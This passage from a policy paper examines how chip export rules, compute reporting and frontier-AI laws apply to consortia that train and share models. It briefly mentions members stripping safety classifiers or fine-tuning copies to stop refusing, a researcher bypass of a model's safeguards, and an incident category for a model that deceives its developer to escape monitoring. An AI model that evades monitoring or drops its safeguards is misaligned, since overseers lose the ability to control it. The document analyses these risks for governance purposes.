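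The rule thus combined a functional test, the number of chips, with a test based on ownership. Two identical clusters in the same city could have faced different terms because their owners were headquartered in different countries. A consortium with members in six countries might not have known which headquarters counted.

Chip companies fought the rule. Their trade association, SIA (2025), complained that officials had written it without formally consulting the industry, and rejected the claim that it would leave most AI technology unaffected. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

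The text that rescinded it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is now the main federal rule on shared hardware. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this is about 750 H100s, which is less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the 2023 order.

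Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so a pool spread over several sites can be one facility. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Chinese-owned company joined a European pool two years after the pool bought its chips, and got access to a thousand H100s, the pool's owner or operator would then need a licence unless the new member was using them to run a commercial recommender system, such as an online shop's.

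It is less clear how to count a member's access. If five members split the hours on a cluster of 3,000 H100s equally, each member's average share is 600 chips, which is below the threshold. But any of them might use the whole cluster for a week, and an official could then count all 3,000 chips for that member.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects a chip exporter to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before it ships anything. Pools outside the United States may therefore have to check who owns their members in order to buy chips. A purely American pool such as Empire AI is largely unaffected, because the licence applies to exports and transfers abroad.

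The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The agency had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the missing authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A think tank brief, IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

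Other bills could pass sooner as part of the yearly defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating language from the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and from the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. House leaders from both parties supported adding some chip restrictions. Outside the United States, The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That requirement is closer to the 2023 order's hardware duty than anything in current US federal law, which has no general rule requiring owners to report a cluster because of its size.

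### What changes when users share the machine

Know-your-customer rules are written for a provider that doesn't know its customers and can turn them away. In a cooperative, each customer is also an owner. The manager knows who the members are, but they choose the board that employs the manager, so the manager may hesitate to report one of them. A law could help by requiring the manager to report directly to the regulator, without the board's approval. The manager should also check who is using each member's account, since a member may lend its computing time to a subsidiary or a client.

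The 2024 cloud proposal might not have covered some shared clusters. It described a customer who contracts with a third party for access to hardware that the customer typically doesn't control. A cooperative with its own legal identity is arguably such a third party. If five firms buy a cluster directly and split the hours by contract, there may be no third party, and each firm could deny being a provider. A reporting duty based on possession avoids that argument because the firms plainly possess the cluster jointly.

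Public pools are in a better position to report than commercial clouds because researchers have to apply for time. An allocation committee reads what each large project is for and how many hours it needs, often months before the work starts. But the committee knows only the plan, and a team may change its model after the award or continue training on another machine. It would help if the application form also asked how many operations the team expects to use in total, across all machines, and whether it will start from somebody else's weights. Public pools could not have avoided the identity checks in the 2024 proposal by not charging, since the proposal explicitly included free services.

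Nobody sees all of a training run on a contributed network. A cloud firm that rents eight H100s to one of Covenant-72B's peers sees a small customer with less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 order's threshold. The peer sees only its own share of the work. The validator's operator sees which accounts sent useful results but may not know who or where their owners are. The operator can still estimate the run's size from the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, without any information about the chips.

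Even on ordinary clusters, developers can divide work among hosts so that none of them sees a reportable amount.

### Three ways to report

| Who reports | What officials learn | What they miss | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool operator, for large jobs | Who used the machine, when and for how many chip-hours | What the user trained, and any work done elsewhere | Public pools |
| The user | The model, its purpose and its total training compute | Runs the user doesn't declare | Contributed networks with a known coordinator |
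| Both, and the regulator compares | All of this, and any mismatch | Runs that neither declares, and small errors | Cooperatives and commercial clouds |

Reporting by operators is practical because there are few large machines and their operators already keep logs. An operator also has less reason than a developer to understate a run, except in a cooperative, where the users own the hardware. But chip-hours are a poor measure of risk. A short fine-tuning job on a powerful model can be more dangerous than a huge climate simulation. An operator that counts only hours will miss the fine-tuning job, and will report the simulation unless it can tell that the simulation isn't AI.

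Users know what they trained and where, so only they can give one total for work on several machines. They also bear the consequences of passing a threshold. In a consortium, though, the members must first agree on who the user is. If an official receives no report, they can't tell whether no training run took place or the members failed to agree.

Tax offices compare what employers say they paid with what workers say they earned, and a regulator could likewise compare the hardware operator's report of a training run with the company's. In the five-firm example, the run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 52 million GB300-hours. If the operator reports those hours and the company reports nothing, the regulator knows which company to ask. If the company reports 10^26 operations, half the true figure, the regulator can't be sure anything is wrong, because inefficient software or a failed run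 could explain the gap. Matching is therefore a good way to find missing reports but a poor way to tell whether a run was just above or just below a threshold. It works only if both reports carry the same project number, which the operator could issue when it grants the computing time.

For a large pool, the operator's report could be shorter than the user's. The operator could file a page when it brings a reportable cluster into service and a few lines for each job above a set number of chip-hours. The user would describe the model. A contributed network may have no operator, so the user's report has to suffice. Whoever runs the part of the network that selects contributions would file it.

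### Privacy, cost and whether anyone reads the reports

Researchers may object that a list of large jobs exposes unpublished work, and companies may object that it reveals their plans to officials who may later work for a rival. But chip-hours and a project number reveal much less than code or data. Operators also don't need to read a program to tell what it does. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. The stronger privacy objection is to the identity checks, because the 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep personal details on every customer, even students on free trials, though a minimum size would remove most of that problem.

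A register of the country's largest clusters would also be useful to spies and saboteurs. BIS called the information it wanted extremely sensitive and promised to keep it confidential by law, but legal confidentiality restricts who may publish the information and doesn't prevent theft. The regulator could reduce the harm from a theft by holding only what it needs, such as a contact and an approximate capacity, and leaving the technical details with the operator.

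BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if only 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one person's time, which would cost a trivial amount compared with 40,000 chips. The burden would be greater for a small university pool, but it wouldn't have to report unless the threshold were far lower. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), objected to using computing thresholds at all. The objection has some force, at least for hardware, because smaller and smaller clusters will reach any fixed speed as chips improve. A regulator could raise the threshold regularly, as the 2023 order allowed.

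Heavy duties might also drive developers away from large data centres. Toner and Fist warned that developers could turn to decentralised or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to regulate. That is a good reason to keep an operator's report short and not make a pool legally responsible for everything its users train.

There is little evidence that such reports do any good. Ansari concludes from the 2023 order that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, but concedes that nobody has tested how accurate it is when people are trying to deceive. Even the claim of feasibility seems too strong, since the order led to one confidential survey of developers and two unfinished proposals. Officials never received regular reports, and outsiders can't tell whether they acted on the survey. BIS also wanted the information mainly to judge whether the defence industry could rely on American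 models, which is a different question from whether a consortium's model is safe.

Supporters can reply that a regulator has to know what exists before it can do anything else, and that keeping a register would build its expertise. A list of clusters would also help in an emergency, when an official with an order to halt a run needs to know whose machine it is on. These are reasons to try reporting, but they don't prove that it works. A legislature could make the operator's duty expire after three or four years unless the agency showed what it had done with the reports.

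## Does passing model weights between members count as release?

Officials can learn that a model exists from reports on hardware and training, but many other duties begin only when the model is released. A company that sells access to the public has clearly released its model, but a consortium that sends the weights to its own members may not have. In that case, twenty organisations could be running the model before anyone has to publish anything about it.

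### Third parties and markets

The New York State Legislature defined "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same definition. Neither text defines "third party", so it is unclear whether another member of a consortium is one. Both definitions cover access as well as possession, so the same doubt arises when members only send requests to a model on somebody else's server.

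One provision of the House bill suggests that a part-owner of a developer can be a third party. It requires a large developer to hire a third party as its auditor, and forbids hiring one that has a financial interest in the developer. If part-owners could never be third parties, the ban would be partly redundant. Courts usually presume that a term has one meaning throughout a law, so a firm with a 20 per cent stake in the developer could well be a third party elsewhere in the bill too. This is not conclusive, because the ban would still be needed to exclude auditors who had lent the developer money.

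The answer also depends on who the developer is. If it is the company that the five firms founded, each firm is a separate legal person and probably a third party. If it is the five firms acting in concert, a copy passed between them stays within the developer. If a New York official treats the firms as one person, their combined revenue counts and the requirements for a safety framework and quarterly summaries on internal use apply, but the sharing also becomes internal use, which needs no transparency report.

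EU law has a different test, which is whether a provider has placed the model on the market. A provider does this when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free. The European Commission counts downloads and cloud services. It also counts internal use if the provider uses its own model in a process essential to a product or service for others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

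The AI Act has two exclusions that protect research. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A consortium of universities and companies may benefit little from either. The first exclusion ends on the day the model reaches the market, even if most members are still experimenting with it, and the "solely" condition in the second is hard to meet if one member always meant to build a product.

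### Weights for a co-developer

Halfway through the project, the company might send the weights to one of the five firms, which trains the model for another month and sends it back. Because the main purpose is development, this is not deployment under either American text, whoever the firm is, and no transparency report is due.

The texts don't cover a change of purpose. The firm may keep its copy when training ends and start using it in its business a year later, without anyone making the model available to it at that point. An official could argue that the company that supplied the copy made the model available when it permitted the business use. Without that argument, a group could send out every copy for development and wait until later to use them in business.

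In Europe, passing weights between members looks like pre-market development, at least if the members run a joint project. If one firm sells its unfinished model to another, the sale is a commercial supply even though the buyer plans more training. The exclusion for pre-market development also does little to delay notification for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, since the Commission expects the provider to notify it during development.

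### Weights for a member's own business

The firms will eventually want to use the finished model. If they are third parties, the company must publish a transparency report by the day it hands over the weights. If they aren't, an ordinary frontier developer has no new duty, because only large developers have to send summaries of internal use. Members might also describe their business use as evaluation. A court would probably look at what they mostly did with the model, but neither text gives a test for the "primary purpose" of a transfer that has two purposes.

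Some groups will dislike publishing anything about a private model. New York lets a developer redact its report to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, if it justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The House bill has a similar rule. It also lets a developer postpone publication when it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the day of deployment. Five firms that only wanted to keep a model from their rivals couldn't postpone publication this way.

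How the model is shared can also matter. In the House bill, releasing weights is an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If the company first hosts the model for its members and later sends each of them a copy, it may have to file two reports. But the bill describes such a modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model, so the doubt about third parties applies here too.

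EU law is clearer that the model is put on the market if a bank uses it to decide on loans, because that affects people's rights, or if a software firm builds it into a product for others. This holds even if the provider is the whole consortium and the bank is part of it. The provider must then write technical documentation for the authorities and meet its other duties, including the heavier ones if the model poses systemic risk. Using the model only to sort a member's own archives might not count, but it probably would if a separate company supplied the weights.

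### Weights for anyone who pays to join

Some groups might give the weights to anyone who pays a $20 joining fee. A court would probably see these members as customers, and so as third parties, just as a wholesale store that charges for membership still sells to the public. They didn't plan the training or share its cost, and they may have no duty to protect the weights. The answer would be less certain for a cooperative that gives every new member a vote.

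In the EU, a model that a club shares with its members for a fee is on the market. Providers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level can skip the technical documentation, but the Commission allows this only if the weights are public and the licence involves no monetisation. A club that charges 20 dollars therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, though it could if it gave the model to everyone for free.

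| Transfer | New York | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a co-developer, for more training | Not deployment | Not deployment | Usually development before the market, though notification may already be due |
| To a member, for its own business | Deployment if the member is a third party, which the act doesn't define | Same, and the auditor rule suggests that a part-owner can be one | On the market if a separate provider supplies it, or if the use serves customers or affects people's rights |
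| To anyone who pays a small fee | Almost certainly deployment | Almost certainly deployment | On the market, without the open-source exemption |

### What sharing does to the risk

A thief needs only one copy. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft among n holders is then 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 10 per cent for five holders and 33 per cent for twenty. In practice, members are rarely equally careful. If four of five members have a 1 per cent risk and the fifth has a 10 per cent risk, the group's risk is 13.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent if the fifth were as careful as the rest. A group's security therefore depends heavily on its weakest member, which may be a university department with one system administrator.

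Sharing also makes safeguards harder to maintain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable's include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone with the underlying weights could run the model without the classifiers. When researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could apply the fix to every user. In a group with five copies, each member would have to install the fix, and any member that found it a nuisance could leave it out. A member could also fine-tune its copy to stop refusing requests altogether, and the others couldn't take that copy back.

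Under New York's wording, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it secures "unreleased" weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. If sending weights to members counts as release, the developer could argue that it no longer has to describe their security, even though more copies now exist. The House bill avoids this problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

### When a theft is an incident

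New York counts unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would count the unauthorised access alone. If a thief copies the weights from one of five members and does nothing with them for six months, the federal bill would require a report and New York's act would not. A report made after someone has been killed or injured can help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent that harm. The federal definition is therefore much better for a group with many copies.

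Both texts also cover unauthorised modification, with the same difference. Under the federal bill, a member that removed the safeguards in breach of the group's rules would cause a reportable incident. But what counts as unauthorised depends on the group's agreement. If members may alter their copies and pass them on as they like, hardly anything they do is unauthorised, so a permissive agreement would produce fewer reportable incidents than a strict one for the same conduct.

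Both definitions also have gaps that matter more to groups than to single companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so in a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, the weights don't qualify until the run passes its halfway point. Stealing them from a co-developer before then would not count as an incident. Another kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its frontier developer to escape monitoring, which doesn't cover a model that deceives a member running its own copy if that member isn't the developer.

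The 72-hour deadline does not help if a member hides a break-in from the developer, because the 72 hours start only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened.

### Members in other countries

Sending weights to a member abroad may also be an export, and so may showing them to a foreign colleague in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. It concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably such a release, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. Answering a user's prompt probably isn't a release, because the user sees neither the weights nor the architecture.

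Whether an export needs a licence depends largely on what the rules list. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights in its AI diffusion rule. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, not open ones. It included weights produced abroad if the developer used advanced chips made with US technology. Another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says an exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export weights, but not to countries under an arms embargo.

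The same rule includes a warning that closely fits joint projects. According to Faegre Drinker, BIS told American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights.

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so its control on weights never had any practical effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in force. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule rescinding it also removed the entry on weights. Sending weights abroad can still require a licence if the recipient is in an embargoed country, is on a US blacklist or plans a forbidden military use.

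The same November rule creates a less obvious problem for groups with a Chinese member. Its licence requirement for data-centre chips applies when the computing power is provided "to or for" a company headquartered in China. Holland & Knight point out that BIS reads "for" broadly, to include a customer from another country that trains advanced models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies them to that company. So if a German firm rents a thousand H100s and shares the finished model with a partner in Beijing, the data centre could need a licence for its next chips, even though no control-list entry covers the weights themselves.

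The Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the 12 June order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited officials' fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable had in the Amazon report.

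On 26 June a second letter allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the letter covered listed entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The letter's legal basis was weak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a military intelligence rule that covers particular countries, not all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

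The government would have a stronger legal case against a group that shares weights, because transferring weights looks much more like an export than chatting with a model does. But its order would achieve less, because a letter of this kind notifies a particular company, and officials would have to write to every member with a copy. Each American university in the group would have to keep its foreign students and staff away from the model. A licence requirement can prohibit a member in Munich from sending its copy elsewhere, but the government can't use it to recover that copy.

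### A test for membership

Legislators could settle the third-party question by defining when a transfer stays inside a group. One possible test has four conditions:

- The group is closed. Existing members must approve each new one, and nobody can join just by paying.
- The regulator has a list of every organisation that holds a copy, including any cloud company that stores one, and the group updates the list before it makes another copy.
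- All holders accept the same written security duties, allow outside checks and tell each other about a breach within a day.
- No holder may pass the weights on, even to its own subsidiary, unless the recipient joins the list.

If a transfer meets all four conditions, it is internal and needs no transparency report. If it fails any of them, the recipient is a third party. The five firms could pass, but the club with the 20-dollar fee would clearly fail. The second letter to Anthropic is a rough precedent for the list, since officials named the organisations they trusted instead of describing a safe user in general terms.

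There are good arguments against such a test. A group of two hundred companies could pass it, and if each used the model on its own customers, the public would be as exposed as if the model were on sale. Legislators could cap the number of holders or, as in the EU, consider whom the members' use affects, but the test would then no longer depend only on membership. The conditions also rest on members' promises, and a regulator may not discover a broken promise until the weights appear online. Large companies could afford the security duties more easily than universities, so the test might give wealthy closed groups a privilege that academic groups couldn't obtain. It would also encourage developers to relabel their customers as members.

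The membership test brings little benefit. When an ordinary frontier developer in New York deploys a model, it must file a report of seven short items, most of which a consortium could write in an afternoon. As long as deployment requires only a short report, a simpler rule would be better: treat every separate legal person as a third party and keep the exclusion for development and evaluation, which already protects joint training. The membership test would be worth its complexity if Congress made deployment conditional on federal testing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, because a consortium might then have to complete the government's testing programme before one member could send the finished model to another.

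## Should the trigger be what a group does or who owns and controls it?

Whether a transfer between members counts as release matters only if the law covers the group. Most of the American texts base coverage on compute and money, while the EU bases it mainly on the model. These choices reflect a disagreement about where the danger lies. Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy analyst and a Yale law professor, think it lies in how a large developer runs its business as a whole, so they want the law to single out large developers. Defenders of compute thresholds think a very large training run is the best early sign of danger, whoever carries it out. Both camps had single companies in mind, and both tests misclassify groups in ways they would rarely misclassify a company.

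### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with dangers that nobody would find by examining a model. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal controls meant to catch one. Other dangers come from combining models. If a developer has a highly capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does, somebody with access to both could do harm that neither would make possible alone. Dozens of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one big model, though each took little compute to train.

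They conclude that officials should continually review a developer's training, testing, security and internal use together. They compare the developer to a bank, where a failure in internal procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Approving drugs one at a time makes sense because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This part of the argument is even stronger for a group. One member may have a capable model and another a model with biological knowledge, and each may be unaware of what the other has. The security of shared weights depends on the most careless member. An official who examined only the joint model would miss all of this.

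Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that tests based on models go out of date. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, at about the time OpenAI released o1, which owed its ability to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) and to the time it spent reasoning before it replied. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Training after the pretraining stage once took about 1 per cent of a model's compute, but by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent.

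They also list problems with counting compute, some of which the European Commission has since settled for Europe. Two are still hard. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing its users pay for might count as training. And if a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold, it is unclear whether the new model should be regulated too. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one state but not in another.

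Companies change more slowly than models, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. Their sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and would also consider counting only spending on computing. A high threshold exempts start-ups and saves the time of the few officials who understand AI.

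Their approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because a covered developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability in whatever it was training, storing or deploying. If the five members of a consortium had each fine-tuned the joint model, nobody would have to decide whether the result was one model or six.

### Joint ventures and other unusual developers

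The words "plans to spend" extend coverage to new developers. A company founded in January with a budget of $1.1 billion for the year would be covered before it had trained anything. In a consortium, though, each member may have its own budget, and there may be no single document that shows what the group plans to spend.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss joint ventures, consortia or cooperatives. They come closest when they say that a rule might apply to "closely related groups of entities", and when they mention "related entities acting in concert" in their conclusion. They define neither phrase, and their sample statute contains neither.

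Ball and Ramakrishnan do answer a related objection, that a developer could split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. American law has tools against this. Courts can disregard a sham company and hold its owners responsible, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking law has tests of common control. They expect such tools to work well in AI because there are so few leading developers that any evasion would be obvious.

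Those tools, however, mostly deal with one owner who has split a business into pieces. In a joint venture, several independent owners build one thing together. Five equal partners may have no common owner, no common management and no wish to evade the rules. If they come from outside the AI industry, officials may not be watching them.

The spending test would also miss the company in the five-firm example, which spends 400 million dollars a year. Treating the five firms as one entity wouldn't help if the joint project were their only AI work, since the total would still be 400 million. If each firm also spent 150 million a year on its own AI research, the total would be 1.15 billion, and whether the test covered them would depend on the undefined phrase about acting in concert.

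Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule for the biggest spenders won't be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leading ones. They say they have no very good answer for the developers the rule wouldn't cover. Nearly all joint projects are in that group.

### The case for looking at the training run

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard defence of using compute as a trigger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts data, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts. The calculation takes little effort, and the owner of the hardware can check it without seeing the developer's code. A developer that stays under the threshold by using less compute with the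 same methods also gets a weaker model, which reduces the incentive to evade the rule.

A compute test also suits groups because the hazard doesn't depend on legal form. Suppose a single company, a joint venture, a cooperative and a university each carry out an identical training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. They end up with the same weights, and a thief could do the same things with any copy. A compute test treats all four alike. A revenue test might cover the company but not the joint venture, and lawyers could change that result by reorganising the shareholdings.

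This holds only if the law adds up the members' contributions, as the EU does. In the United States, a group that divides a training run by contract may still escape the rules unless a court treats its members as one person. Under a functional test, officials must still decide who is responsible for carrying out the duties, but they can at least do so after establishing that the model is covered.

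Outsiders can also check more easily whether a group meets a functional test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warns against rules that let each organisation decide for itself whether it is covered. An earlier AI law in New York worked that way, and hardly anybody complied. A control test has the same weakness when applied to a group, because the details of who controls it may be in a private shareholder agreement that officials see only after the group has admitted that it is covered. A closed group can also keep its parameter and token counts private, but the data centre will still have a record of the chip-hours.

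Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that legal form does affect the hazard, because a company with a security department will probably protect a model better than a university will. This difference is a reason to impose different duties on the two or to inspect them differently, but not to exempt the university because it earns less.

### How far compute has come apart from capability

The case for a trigger based on what a group does depends on compute remaining a reasonable guide to capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the rules treat the scale of pretraining as a bottleneck where governments can monitor and control AI, and that this bottleneck may be disappearing. Companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more compute on each answer, so the same model's performance varies with how long it runs.

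Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, they matter a great deal for groups, because several joint models have already used more than 10^24 operations. A pool is also well suited to sampling many answers, since separate attempts at a problem can run on separate machines. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the 2023 US order places any duty on computing at run time.

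Distillation has a similar effect. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage.

Better algorithms let capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips push more and more ordinary models above it. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler admit that it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but it also brings in organisations with less money, for which the duties are a heavier burden, and this is a reason to raise it. Universities and small consortia would be among the first of these organisations.

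Counting compute takes more work than it used to, but it is still possible. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the EU's hardware-based method. During reinforcement learning, the developers ran another 32 chips only to score the model's answers, and counted them separately. If each of those chips managed 10^15 useful operations per second for a month, together they would add about 8 × 10^22 operations, nearly enough to reach the EU's lower threshold alone. In a consortium, the scoring might run on another member's machines, and the coordinator could easily leave it out of the count.

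A compute threshold can fail more completely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says such thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. The first condition would fail if a group could train a dangerous model across many small clusters, each of them permitted. Possible remedies include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers, and using intelligence agencies. All of these are far more intrusive than requiring groups to report the size of a training run.

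Training compute is an imprecise measure of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A twentyfold error is larger than the gap between the EU's upper threshold and the American one, so a model just below either threshold may be as capable as one above it. The error is still small compared with the differences in compute among joint projects. Even if its compute were multiplied by twenty, the abandoned Orion-100B run would be nearly a thousand times below 10^25. Officials can therefore use compute to decide which groups to ignore, but it is too crude to show which models are dangerous.

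### Testing what the model can do

The obvious alternative is to test for danger directly. A law could cover any model that finds software vulnerabilities above a set skill level, regardless of who built it, who owns shares in the developer, or how much compute was used. Such a test would cover a capable distilled model and exempt a very large but weak one.

The US government has begun to use a test of this kind. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, created the category "covered frontier model". Officials are to decide which models belong in it through a classified process that measures advanced cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision, and developers can ask about models still in development, eWeek's *Trump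 Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* (2026) reports. The arrangement is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before release. A consortium could submit its joint model like any other developer, but it might be unable to tell its foreign members what a classified test had found.

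Capability tests come too late to trigger rules about training. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but learns its test results only after development and its number of users only after release. A law can't sensibly require a developer to handle training data carefully if the developer learns it is covered only after training ends. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler would not use capability as a first filter.

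Discovering a dangerous ability late does more damage when a group trains the model. A company that discovers one in a finished model can withhold the only copy, but in a run like Covenant-72B's, copies would already have spread.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if a dangerous finding brings a developer under the law, developers have a reason not to test for danger. In a consortium, each member could also hope that another member would do the testing, and all of them might be content if nobody did. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a law might one day cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, but they urge caution while experts still disagree about what to measure.

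The EU's criteria also include a model's reach, with 10,000 registered business users as one sign of high impact. That threshold makes sense for a chatbot that much of an industry depends on, but it is useless for a closed group like the five firms, which would count as only five business users.

### Which groups each test gets wrong

Revenue is the easiest figure to find but the least connected to AI. A revenue test misses a consortium funded by dues, grants or its shareholders' capital, however large its model. A pure revenue test can also treat a university laboratory as a large developer, because the university may have a teaching hospital that takes in billions of dollars a year from patients. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because such measures would overlook small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek in China, and include big firms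 from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

Recent merger cases suggest that a control test misses unequal partners as well as equal ones. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, reviews eight deals between AI laboratories and large technology companies that competition authorities in four jurisdictions examined. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law. The British authority accepted that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through its investment, its supply of computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology, but decided that this fell short of control. By that standard, a 20 per cent stake in a joint venture is very unlikely to count as control.

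A legislator could require only "material influence" instead, a lower standard that British law already uses. Vaithyanathan warns that a standard loose enough to cover scattered influence also covers ordinary investment. If a pension fund held a large stake in a start-up, the fund's income might be counted as the start-up's.

Another fix would be to count each owner's revenue in proportion to its stake. For the five firms, that means adding 20 per cent of 400 million dollars five times, which gives 400 million dollars, still below the states' threshold. This method always produces an average of the owners' revenues, weighted by their stakes, so a venture of fifty medium-sized firms would look no bigger than one medium-sized firm.

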